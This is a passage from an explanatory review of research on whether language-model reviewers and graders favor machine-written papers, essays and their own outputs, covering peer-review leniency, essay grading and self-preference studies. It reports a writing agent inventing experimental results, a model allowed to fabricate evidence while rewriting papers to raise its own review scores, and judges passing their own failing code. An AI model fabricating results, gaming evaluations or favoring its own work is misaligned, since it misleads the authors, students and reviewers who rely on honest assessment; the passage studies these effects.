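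Leniency toward weak papers could therefore explain all of the 0.10 points in the paired comparison, but not the original 0.38. Most of the 0.38 disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, before they had taken quality into account, so that part probably came from differences between the papers. This makes "only leniency" a slightly misleading summary of the result.

The table shows what remained of the extra kindness in each quality band.

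| Score from the set-aside review | AI-assisted papers | Human papers | Extra kindness | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | 2,595 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.09 | 0.52 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | 1,287 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

None of the differences is significant. Weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers in each band, they average about 0.05 points, half the paired figure.

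### How much the null result can rule out

With so few AI-assisted papers, the bands could easily miss a modest effect. Suppose that the difference between the two kinds of review varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible given how widely ICLR scores vary. With 66 papers, the standard error of the average is then

1.5 / √66 ≈ 0.18,

and the extra kindness would have to reach about 0.3 points to be significant. With 29 papers it would have to reach about 0.46, so even the 0.37 points in the top band fell short.

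The full paired sample, with 405 AI-assisted papers, gives a better estimate. Under the same assumption, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.24 points, which is consistent with a small amount of favoritism but not with the 0.38 points in the raw averages. The p-value of 0.058 also comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect extra kindness but not extra harshness. A two-tailed test would give about 0.12.

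Sharma and colleagues also ran their regression within each quality band. In the two middle bands, where acceptance is least certain, the extra kindness was about 0.5 points, a significant result. But the regression again compares different papers. The paired differences for those bands, 0.08 and −0.09, nearly cancel out, and with 131 papers the margin of error is about a quarter of a point, so an effect of half a point should have shown up. The most likely explanation is that the middling AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews were better than those that didn't.

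The results for accepted papers give only limited support to the idea that the effect comes from weak submissions. The researchers suggest this because the extra leniency among papers that ICLR accepted was 0.13 points and not significant. However, the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.39, which includes the 0.38 points found in the full set, and only 164 reviews in this group were AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers. Leniency is also hard to detect among accepted papers, because a paper usually needs high scores from every reviewer to be accepted, which leaves little room for lenient and strict reviewers to differ.

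Nearly all the published papers from NeurIPS and ICML are accepted ones too. Sharma and colleagues describe the results for these conferences as similarly null, but they report in their appendix a significant extra kindness of 0.18 points on a 1-to-6 scale at NeurIPS 2025 (*p* = 0.031). The estimates for NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2025 were positive but not significant. One significant result in several tests is weak evidence, especially when it comes from a regression that compares different papers.

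The word-frequency detector may also miss text by Claude or Gemini, because its word lists come from computer science abstracts and the versions that older OpenAI models made of them. If it mislabels papers or reviews roughly at random, the measured difference between the groups will be smaller than the real one. A 15% threshold also puts lightly polished papers in the same category as fully machine-written ones, so a preference that applied mainly to fully machine-written text would be hard to find.

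### When a model writes the whole review

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences to see how a model judges them without human editing. Nearly all of its scores for ICLR papers were 6 or 7, whatever the human reviewers thought of the paper. Such tightly grouped scores are lenient toward weak papers and give an editor almost no information.

GPT-4o's scores were 2.25 points above the human average for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 points above it for human-written papers. This 0.63-point difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but it disappeared among accepted ICLR papers (−0.04) and in the NeurIPS and ICML samples.

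Bunched scores produce this pattern automatically. Imagine a reviewer that gives every paper the same score *c*. Its kindness to a group of papers is *c* minus the average human score for that group, so its extra kindness toward AI-assisted papers is

(*c* − *h*ᴀɪ) − (*c* − *h*ʜᴜᴍᴀɴ) = *h*ʜᴜᴍᴀɴ − *h*ᴀɪ,

where *h*ᴀɪ and *h*ʜᴜᴍᴀɴ are the average human scores for AI-assisted and human papers. The constant drops out, and what remains is the human reviewers' own gap between the two groups. At ICLR 2025 that gap was about 0.90 points. A reviewer that paid no attention to the papers would therefore have seemed more biased than GPT-4o did. If the sampled papers were typical, GPT-4o actually scored the AI-assisted ones about 0.27 points lower than the human ones. Among accepted papers human reviewers saw no gap between the groups, so there was no gap for the bunched scores to turn into apparent kindness.

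This is the strongest part of the case for leniency, but it also depends on the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers avoided GPT-5 because its training data probably included the original reviews.

Later models have also given weak papers high scores. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. They told it to be critical and gave it a sample paper for each possible score, on which all the human reviewers had agreed. The model still scored weak papers higher than the human reviewers had, though its scores for strong papers were closer to theirs.

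The size of the effect varies widely in real reviews. An earlier study of ICLR by Russo Latona and colleagues found a difference of 0.14 points between reviews of the same paper. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 scored papers one point higher on average. Another detector classed 21% of that year's reviews as generated or heavily edited by AI. Heavier use of AI could explain part of the larger difference, since Sharma and colleagues counted reviews with much lighter editing.

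Models aren't lenient in every role. After the reviews come in, a senior researcher called an area chair writes a metareview that recommends acceptance or rejection. Given the same review scores, chairs whose metareviews were AI-assisted had about 24% higher odds of accepting a paper, which would raise an even chance to 55%. But when GPT-4o made the recommendation alone, it accepted only 19% of 230 papers, while the chairs had accepted 47%. GPT-4o was far too strict as a chair, even though it was far too generous as a reviewer. It seems to have misjudged the threshold for acceptance in both roles, and this made it lenient in only one of them.

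### Papers that a model wrote from start to finish

A different experiment found an advantage that leniency can't easily explain. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) matched 100 human papers submitted to ICLR with machine-written papers on the same topics. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine papers, starting from the human papers' keywords. In the 2026 update, three newer models reviewed the papers. The table shows the average scores and the share of papers that reached the acceptance threshold of 6.

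| Reviewer | Human papers | Machine papers | Difference | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 0.33 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 0.17 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 0.14 | 47% | 71% |

The differences in score are small, but they decided many cases because many papers scored close to 6. For Gemini, a difference of 0.14 points came with a 24-percentage-point gap in acceptance rates.

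A lenient reviewer pushes the scores of weak and strong papers closer together, at the extreme giving every paper the same score. Leniency toward weak papers can shrink or erase a gap between two groups, but it can't put the weaker group ahead. GPT-5.5 also gave the human papers almost exactly the same average score as ICLR's reviewers had, about 5.4, so it wasn't generous to them overall. If the machine papers were worse, something other than leniency must have raised their scores.

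Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the machine-written papers were worse. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared 15 of the pairs, with two people judging each pair, without knowing who wrote which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine paper in 33.3%, and the rest were ties.

That is 17 judgments to 10, with three ties. If the judges had no preference, chance would favor the human papers at least this strongly about 12% of the time. A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs in which the machine paper's advantage was largest, at about 0.8 points. Any reviewer makes errors, and the model's errors are most likely to have favored the machine paper in these pairs. People would tend to disagree with the model on them even if its errors favored human papers just as often elsewhere. A random sample of pairs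 would have avoided this. As in the abstract-choice experiment, the human comparison is too weak to support the conclusion.

The machine papers also reported experiments that nobody had run. The writing agent predicted the results because full experiments would have cost too much. Li and colleagues limited the invented improvements to the size of those in the matching human paper, which removed the most obvious unfair advantage. But invented results can still be tidier than real ones, which have to be reported however they turn out. A reviewer who knew that the results were predictions would reject the paper immediately. The review models were given only the manuscript, so the study shows how persuasive a plausible manuscript can be rather than how models value machine research.

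Subject matter may explain part of the advantage too. All three models scored papers that expose the failures or risks of AI systems 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods that human reviewers had rated equally. If a fifth of the human papers were of this kind and none of the machine-written ones were, GPT-5.5's penalty of 0.475 points would alone produce a gap of about 0.1 points, almost a third of that model's total gap.

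A second test in the study avoids both the invented results and the difference in topic. A model rewrote human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content, including the reported results. Once it had rewritten 40% of the text, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point rise is comparable to the gaps in the main experiment and is better evidence that the reviewers responded to the writing, though they could still have been rewarding clearer prose.

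### Whether rewriting a paper raises its score

An author who expects a machine reviewer might have a model rewrite the paper until its score goes up. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested this on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for several major conferences on language technology. The open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, edited it in response to its own review, and repeated the process ten times. The model could make only cosmetic edits in one version of the experiment and could fabricate evidence in another.

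Machine reviewers often change their scores for no reason, so the researchers also had the model review the unedited papers again. The table shows how the final scores compared with the first ones.

| Editing | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| No explicit limit | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

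Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, but they also rose for 27% of papers with no editing at all. On average, cosmetic editing raised scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. An author who tries it once is more likely to gain than to lose, but more than one in five papers scored lower after the edits.

Papers that human reviewers had rejected gained more from cosmetic editing. Their scores rose in 42% of cases and fell in 19%, compared with 33% and 24% for accepted papers. This is a problem for using machine reviewers to filter out weak work, though rejected papers may have gained more partly because they had more awkward passages to fix.

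Allowing the model to fabricate didn't help much. It rarely invented results outright and mostly added to the description of the methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training limited the fabrication, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper and were penalized in the next review.

The cosmetic edits may have improved the papers. They mostly clarified and reorganized passages, which a human reviewer might also reward, and no human reviewed the edited versions. Qwen was both editor and reviewer, so the higher scores could reflect a preference for its own text or for machine text in general. It also had access to the reviewer's complaints when editing. A real author wouldn't know which model the reviewer uses or how it is prompted, and Hatzel and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on both.

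Scores from these models carry little information. The best of six models, with its most accurate prompt, missed the average human score by 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, while giving every paper a 2.5 missed it by 0.68. Human reviewers don't agree closely either (the correlation between two reviews of the same paper was only 0.26), which limits how well anyone can measure a paper's quality. Sharma and colleagues measured it with a single review they had set aside, so many papers in their quality bands must belong in a different band.

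### ICML's two policies

Sharma and colleagues say that ICML 2026 requires authors and reviewers to declare their AI use and matches them accordingly. They worry that this matching would worsen any favoritism AI-assisted reviewers show toward AI-assisted papers. They expect the policy to let in more weak AI-assisted papers because AI-assisted reviews are lenient.

ICML's published policy works differently. Authors declare whether their reviewers may use AI, but not how they wrote the paper. Someone who generated a whole paper with ChatGPT could still insist on reviewers who use no AI. Papers whose authors allow AI get some reviewers who may use it and some who may not. Reviewers with permission may use AI to help them understand the paper and polish the review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

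ICML chose two policies because its reviewers disagreed. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with 74 replies, in which about 40% strongly preferred banning LLMs and about 30% strongly preferred allowing them. The organizers also assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy at random so they could detect systematic differences in scores and compensate for them.

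Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviewers who could use AI wrote reviews 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated these slightly better. Allowing limited help from AI evidently didn't make reviewers more generous.

In an anonymous survey with 1,486 respondents, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those with permission admitted at least one forbidden use. The organizers caught far fewer violations, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They found 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of the total, and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible.

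Even so, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers with permission used AI, about four times the share under the ban. If using AI in itself made reviewers lenient, the two groups' scores should have differed. The higher scores that Sharma and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the kind of reviewer who uses AI. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't control for differences between reviewers, and someone short of time might both use a chatbot and score generously. Alternatively, leniency may appear mainly when reviewers let the model judge the paper, which neither policy allowed.

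The experiment's main results don't separate AI-written papers from human-written ones, so they can't show favoritism or rule it out. But the random assignment would allow a much better test: running a detector on the submitted papers and checking whether the AI-assisted ones gained more from the permissive policy than the others did. It is also uncertain whether a generous score came from the model or from the person using it. An experiment described by NeurIPS could help show which, because it will log every prompt from participating reviewers and every response from the model.

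## Essay grading and the question of whether machine-written text is better

Laurito and colleagues count a preference for machine text as bias when people don't share it, but Yu suggested that the machine text might communicate better. The product and résumé studies can't show who is right, because their human comparisons were small and nobody had defined what a good description or summary should contain. Essay graders have such a definition in their rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each. Many essays also have scores from trained human graders.

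A model is right to give a machine-written essay full marks for spelling if the essay has no spelling mistakes. But it overrates the essay if it also gives full marks for a weak or missing argument.

### How an automated grader scores an essay

Automated essay grading is older than chatbots. E-rater, a program from the American testing company ETS, measures things like grammatical errors, word length and the number of parts in an essay, and combines them into a score. ETS uses it alongside human raters to grade essays in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Other graders are small language models such as BERT, which researchers train on thousands of essays that people have scored.

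A chatbot can grade essays from instructions alone. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI and Google grade 1,545 essays from trial runs of Estonia's national exams for grades 9 and 12. The rubric has nine criteria, such as argumentation, vocabulary and punctuation, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27 points. The researchers sent each essay to the model nine times, once for each criterion, with a description of what earns each score. The model explained its reasoning and then gave a score.

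### How closely models agree with human graders

The simplest measure of agreement is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the human one. The signed error keeps the plus and minus signs, so scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. For the twelfth-grade essays, GPT-4.1 had a mean absolute error of 4.97 points and a signed error of +4.68, so nearly all of its error came from scoring essays higher than the human graders did.

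A small signed error doesn't mean that a model can tell good essays from bad ones. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found almost no correlation between DeepSeek v2's scores and those of human graders, although its scores were about right on average. Researchers therefore also report *quadratic weighted kappa*,

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (the same average if the marks were paired at random).

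Identical marks give a kappa of 1. A grader that gave every essay the average mark would have a kappa of 0, even if its marks were close to the human marks.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The highest agreement with human markers, measured by kappa, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and which model did best varied by university. The models put work in the same degree class as the human markers 35% to 65% of the time, according to the University of Cambridge (2026).

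Human markers aren't a precise standard either. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers' scores in British psychology courses. In Estonia, 5.5% of the 2023 twelfth-grade essays went to a third marker because the first two scores were more than 30% apart.

All three models also gave the weakest assignments too many marks and the strongest too few. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* describes the same pattern in bioscience essays, where the model's mark for a single essay could differ from the human mark by up to 40 marks.

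### Separating extra credit from quality

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human graders give AI essays 0.5 points more than student essays on average, and a model gives them 0.9 points more. The human graders share 0.5 points of that preference, so only the difference of 0.4 is a candidate for bias. In general,

extra credit = (*M*ᴀɪ − *M*ꜱᴛᴜᴅᴇɴᴛ) − (*G*ᴀɪ − *G*ꜱᴛᴜᴅᴇɴᴛ),

where *M* is the model's average score and *G* is the human graders' average score. The calculation requires all four averages.

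General leniency doesn't change the gap between a model's average scores for AI and human essays, because adding a point to every essay raises both averages equally. Compression shrinks the gap, which can look like bias. If human graders score the AI essays 0.5 points higher, a model that shrinks every difference to 60% of its size but has no preference for machine text scores them only 0.3 points higher and seems biased against them. (These numbers are invented too.) If human graders score the AI essays lower, the same model seems to favor them, as GPT-4o did in peer review, where its scores were bunched together.

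### Human readers also score machine essays higher

Some of the advantage of machine essays clearly doesn't come from machine graders. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) found that teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays higher than students' essays.

In a Korean study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined which criteria produce such a gap. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature, rather than a language model, scored six student essays and 24 essays by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The student essays averaged 53.44 points and the machine essays 71.79, a gap of 18.35 points. The table shows how much the criteria widened or narrowed the gap.

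| Criterion | Points added to the machine essays' lead |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other orthographic norms | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria together | +8.53 |
| Varied vocabulary | −0.06 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

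Orthography and register account for 45% of the gap between machine and human essays. All 72 ratings of machine essays reached the maximum for orthography, and 70 reached it for register. But the machine essays would still lead by about 10 points without these two criteria, and they also scored higher for evidence and organization.

The rubric gives half of its points to expression, while the official Korean framework it draws on gives expression 10 points out of 45. This difference in weighting does not cause the gap, which would be about 19 points if expression had the official weight and content and organization kept their ratio of four to one.

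The readers agreed least about the qualities on which students did best. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of their average was 0.82 for the total score, but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Readers can count spelling mistakes, but they may have different ideas of what is creative. A school that wanted more consistent grading might therefore drop the criteria that favor human writers.

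The study used only two student essays for each of three school levels. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from AI, and they guessed the source of each essay as they scored it. The gap was 24.75 points at elementary level and 8.63 at high school level. One likely reason is that the models wrote too well when asked to write like young children. Readers used the same rubric for all ages, so they could not penalize an essay for sounding too old for its supposed author.

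### What full marks in the Estonian exam show

Karjus and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 20 twelfth-grade essays and then grade them. Nineteen got the full 27 points and one got 26, for an average of 26.95. Human graders had given the students' essays an average of 13.95, and none of the 764 student essays got full marks from both graders.

GPT-4.1 scored its own essays 8.75 points higher on average than the students' essays, which it gave an average of 18.2. No human graded the machine essays, so there is no human average to compare with GPT-4.1's score for them. If human graders had given them an average of 22.7, the gap between machine and student essays would have been the same for both graders, and GPT-4.1 would have given its own work no extra credit. A lower human average would suggest that GPT-4.1 overrated its own work. That could reflect a preference for its own writing or for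 machine text in general, and the study can't distinguish the two because no other model wrote or graded the essays.

Karjus and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a contest between students and machines. The students wrote under time pressure in a trial exam that they may not have taken seriously, while GPT-4.1 was given the rubric rewritten as advice. The researchers conclude from the high scores that current rubrics describe qualities that a model can produce on request. They don't think the scores show that writing has lost its educational value, since an essay is only the outcome of the learning behind it. But they think such exams are becoming hard to defend as a way of identifying the best schools or students.

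### How large the extra credit is

In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on essays by school pupils and learners of English, then had them score those essays and 3,023 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models gave the GPT essays scores 10% to 15% higher on average. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, cite this study as evidence that graders based on large language models favor machine essays, though it didn't use chatbots as graders.

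No humans scored the GPT essays, so it isn't clear how far they deserved their higher scores. They may well have been better than the work of 13-year-olds. But older kinds of grader, trained on the same human essays, scored the human text considerably higher. Since the graders disagreed about which text was better, at least some of them misjudged the machine text.

ETS researchers Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) did collect human scores in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*. They had ten models write 200 essays each. Professional GRE raters, who didn't know that AI had written any of the essays, scored them from 0 to 6, and so did e-rater. The table shows the average scores for six of the models.

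| Writer model | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater scored the essays of the five better models 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than human raters did. It gave all of GPT-4o's essays a 5 or a 6, while human raters gave those scores to 61%. ETS calibrated e-rater on human essays, where it agrees well with human raters, so the average difference on those essays is presumably close to zero. If so, nearly all of the difference in the table is credit that e-rater gives machine-written essays but not human ones. Compression of scores toward the middle of the scale may explain part of the 2.22-point difference for the first Llama, but it can't explain the difference for GPT-4o,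 whose essays were already in the upper half.

Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains how a grader like e-rater can work well on human essays but fail on machine-written ones. Human writers who use good grammar and organize their essays clearly also tend to reason well, so e-rater can treat grammar and organization as indirect signs of good reasoning. A chatbot produces both whether or not its reasoning is good, and e-rater still gives them the usual credit.

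This is the clearest measurement of extra credit, but e-rater isn't a language model. Evidence about chatbots is more limited. In an uncontrolled comparison of his own ratings of student projects with a model's, the lecturer Carlos Fenollosa found that the model gave very high marks to badly reasoned reports that he believed students had written with ChatGPT.

A study of admissions essays comes closer to a proper test. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had a language model score essays to an American master's program on seven qualities, from grammar to leadership. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, half of them probably written by AI, and the researchers weighted the seven scores to predict the officers' ratings. At the same weighted score and the same level of suspicion about AI, the officers rated AI-written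 essays 0.02 points higher than human ones on a six-point scale (95% interval about −0.18 to 0.22).

If the weighted score had given AI essays a lot of extra credit, the officers would have rated them clearly lower than human essays with the same score. But the researchers chose the weights to match these officers' ratings, and half of the essays were by AI, so the model's unweighted scores might still have been inflated for AI essays. The result suggests that an employer or school can correct an automated grader by calibrating it on people's scores for both human and AI text, which ETS had no reason to do when it built e-rater.

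### Whether language models overvalue good prose

Chatbots seem to share e-rater's weakness to some degree. Corsi and colleagues measured 32 features of language in each assignment, such as varied vocabulary and complex sentences, and found that the models' marks correlated with them more closely than human marks did. Averaging the three models' marks didn't reliably improve accuracy, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. These results don't directly show a preference for machine text, but if a model gives too much weight to the features that AI improves most easily, AI essays should get higher marks as a result.

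The halo effect that Laurito and colleagues proposed has less support in essay grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit with methods fixed in advance, found no convincing evidence that a strong impression on one criterion raised models' other scores more than it raised trained human raters' scores. It did find that models differed greatly in strictness. The essays came from existing collections of student writing, so machine-written prose might still produce a halo effect that student prose doesn't.

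Human graders can also err in the opposite direction and underrate AI essays. In the admissions study, officers rated an essay about 0.11 points lower for each step up a six-step scale of how strongly they suspected AI, even when its measured quality was the same. Compared with those ratings, a model that ignored authorship would appear to give extra credit to essays that looked like AI. The GRE raters had no reason to suspect AI, which makes their scores a better standard.

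### Polish as evidence of ability

Even a perfectly accurate score for an essay may be a poor guide to its author's ability. A shop needs a clear description of a lamp, whoever wrote it, but a teacher reads an essay to find out what the student can do. Inoshita and colleagues argue that grading has always rested on the assumption that good text reflects its writer's ability, and that AI has broken this link.

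In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin (2025) let computer science students at a Swedish university write a report alone, revise their own draft with a chatbot, or have the chatbot write the report and then approve it. Fellow students, who didn't know how each report was produced, judged the chatbot's reports to be better written. In a supervised exam on the same topics the next day, the three groups did about equally well. The 118 participants chose their own method, so the study can't show how AI affected their learning, but it does show that the better-written reports didn't come from students who knew more.

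An example with invented numbers shows what happens to a grader who relies on polish. Half of a class are strong writers. Without AI, 80% of the strong writers and 20% of the weak ones hand in polished essays, so a polished essay comes from a strong writer 80% of the time. Now half of each group starts using a chatbot that polishes everything. Polished essays then come from 90% of the strong writers and 60% of the weak ones, and the chance that one comes from a strong writer falls to

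0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

An unpolished essay still comes from a strong writer 20% of the time. So a strong student who writes a polished essay without a model's help now gets less credit for it, even though the grader has no preference for machine text and judges every essay correctly.

Inoshita and colleagues found a related effect when a model revised 1,375 school essays in three ways. The revisions removed 70% to 78% of the variation in how the essays' parts fit together. A criterion can't distinguish between students who all score about the same on it. But the effect depended on the instructions, since asking the model to strengthen the argument made the essays vary more in depth.

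Unaided ability isn't always the right thing to measure in job applicants. Someone who will write with AI at work may reasonably apply with AI too, and their application is a fair sample of their future output. But if the AI supplied the ideas, the employer learns little about the applicant's judgment or knowledge.

### Students who wrote without help

How much students lose by writing without AI depends on how the school uses the marks. If it grades against a fixed standard, a classmate's AI essay doesn't lower anyone's mark. If it ranks students or has a limited number of places, an honest student can lose a place to someone with a better AI essay even when the grader is fair, and a grader that favors AI text makes this more likely. Hao notes that this is mainly a problem for unsupervised work, since schools can keep chatbots out of exam halls.

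Supervising an exam doesn't protect students from a model that marks down their writing style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen scored essays with informal or non-native phrasing lower than human graders did, though the models could recognize correct answers in mathematics and programming regardless of wording. Score compression would also lower the marks of the best writers, including some who wrote without AI help.

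In the one set of real decisions among these studies, applicants who avoided AI did somewhat better. Isley and colleagues examined applications to the master's program from 2023 and 2024, when human officers made the decisions and the rules banned AI. After they adjusted for about 400 details of each application, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission. The typical applicant who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays, which corresponds to a chance about 3.5 points lower. Applicants who used AI may still have differed from those who didn't in ways the data didn't record.

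If a program had a model read the essays, this penalty could disappear, and machine-written essays might get extra credit instead. Having teachers check the model's marks may not be enough to protect students who write without AI. In an experiment, 1,300 teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade when it was labeled as AI-generated, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

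## Whether models recognize their own writing or reward a style

An employer who wants to stop a screening model from favoring machine-written text needs to know why it does. If the model recognizes its own writing, switching to one that few applicants use would solve much of the problem. If it rewards a style that most models share, switching would help little, and the employer would have to correct for the style. If it reacts to information about who wrote the text, removing that information would be enough.

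### Can a model pick out its own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) make the best-known case for *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by a person or another model. In one prompt it had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the better one. They use "self" in a purely practical sense, so a model can pass the test without any concept of itself.

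GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models were best at telling their summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 couldn't tell its own from those of the two GPT models at all. The task was harder when the model saw only one summary, as an evaluator does when it scores applications one at a time. In that version, GPT-4 rarely identified any summary as its own, even those it had written.

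The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to pick out their own summaries. With examples from 500 articles, both models became more than 90% accurate. Their self-preference also rose, roughly in a straight line with their self-recognition. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies to compare summaries by length, number of vowels or readability. These copies fell on the same line, which suggested that the link didn't depend on the training task.

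But the fine-tuning may have created some of the link. The model answered both questions with "1" or "2", so a model trained to give the number of its own summary might keep giving that number when asked which summary is better. The control tasks don't rule this out, because none of them trained a model to pick its own summary. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support a causal link but don't prove it.

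Later support comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). The researchers had twelve models write code and then judge whether each program would pass a series of tests. Running the tests showed which judgments were wrong. The researchers then compared how often an evaluator wrongly passed its own failing code with how often it wrongly passed failing code by unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

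They also asked nine of the models whether they had written each piece of code. When the models recognized their own code, the ratio was 1.88. When they didn't, it was 0.72, meaning they were stricter with their own code than with other models' code. On a second task, checking whether a text followed simple instructions such as avoiding commas, recognition made little difference (1.16 against 1.09).

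The result for code is what we would expect if models favored code they recognize as their own. But a model may also be more willing to claim code as its own because the code looks correct to it, and it would pass such code no matter who wrote it.

### Justified and unjustified self-preference

A capable model should often choose its own answer, because its answer is often better. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that the usual comparison of scores mixes this justified self-preference with bias. To separate the two, they use "gold judgments" as a proxy for the true quality of each answer.

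Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answer beats a rival's on 60 questions out of 100. As the evaluator, the model picks its own answer on 57 of those 60, which is justified. It also picks its own answer on 16 of the 40 questions where the rival's is better, which is not. It has chosen itself 73 times instead of 60, and the excess is

0.40 × 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.13.

Even the 16 unjustified choices don't prove that the model favors itself. It answered those questions badly, so it is probably also bad at judging answers to them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. Where the evaluator's own answer was worse, they replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model and had the evaluator choose again. If the model in the example picks the other model's bad answers 14 times out of 40, only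 2 of its 16 unjustified choices point to self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, making 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. They attribute the rest to the evaluator's uncertainty on questions that are hard for it.

The remaining self-preference was substantial for some models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 32B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 67.6% of being the better choice, compared with about 50.5% for other models' wrong answers, a difference of 17 points. The overall findings held when the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer, which tested whether a model was simply agreeing with its own answer.

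One of the reruns used the news summaries from the self-recognition study, with GPT-5 as the reference judge. In one of the two news collections, when GPT-5 preferred the competing summary, GPT-4 gave its own losing summary a 49% chance of being better, but gave other models' losing summaries about 67%. GPT-3.5 also rated its own losing summaries lower than other models', and both models did the same on the other collection. These samples were small (59 to 173 articles), and GPT-5's verdicts may differ from people's. Still, if GPT-4 didn't favor its own weak summaries over other models' weak ones, there is much less self-preference for self-recognition to explain.

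The control's replacement answers also come from models, so the comparison subtracts any general preference for machine text. The 10.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how an evaluator would treat a person's writing.

Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in some newer models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code by unrelated models. These errors may still have been rare, since a ratio of 20 could come from rates such as 4% and 0.2%, and GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time. Ten of the other eleven evaluators had much lower ratios, between 0.8 and 2.2.

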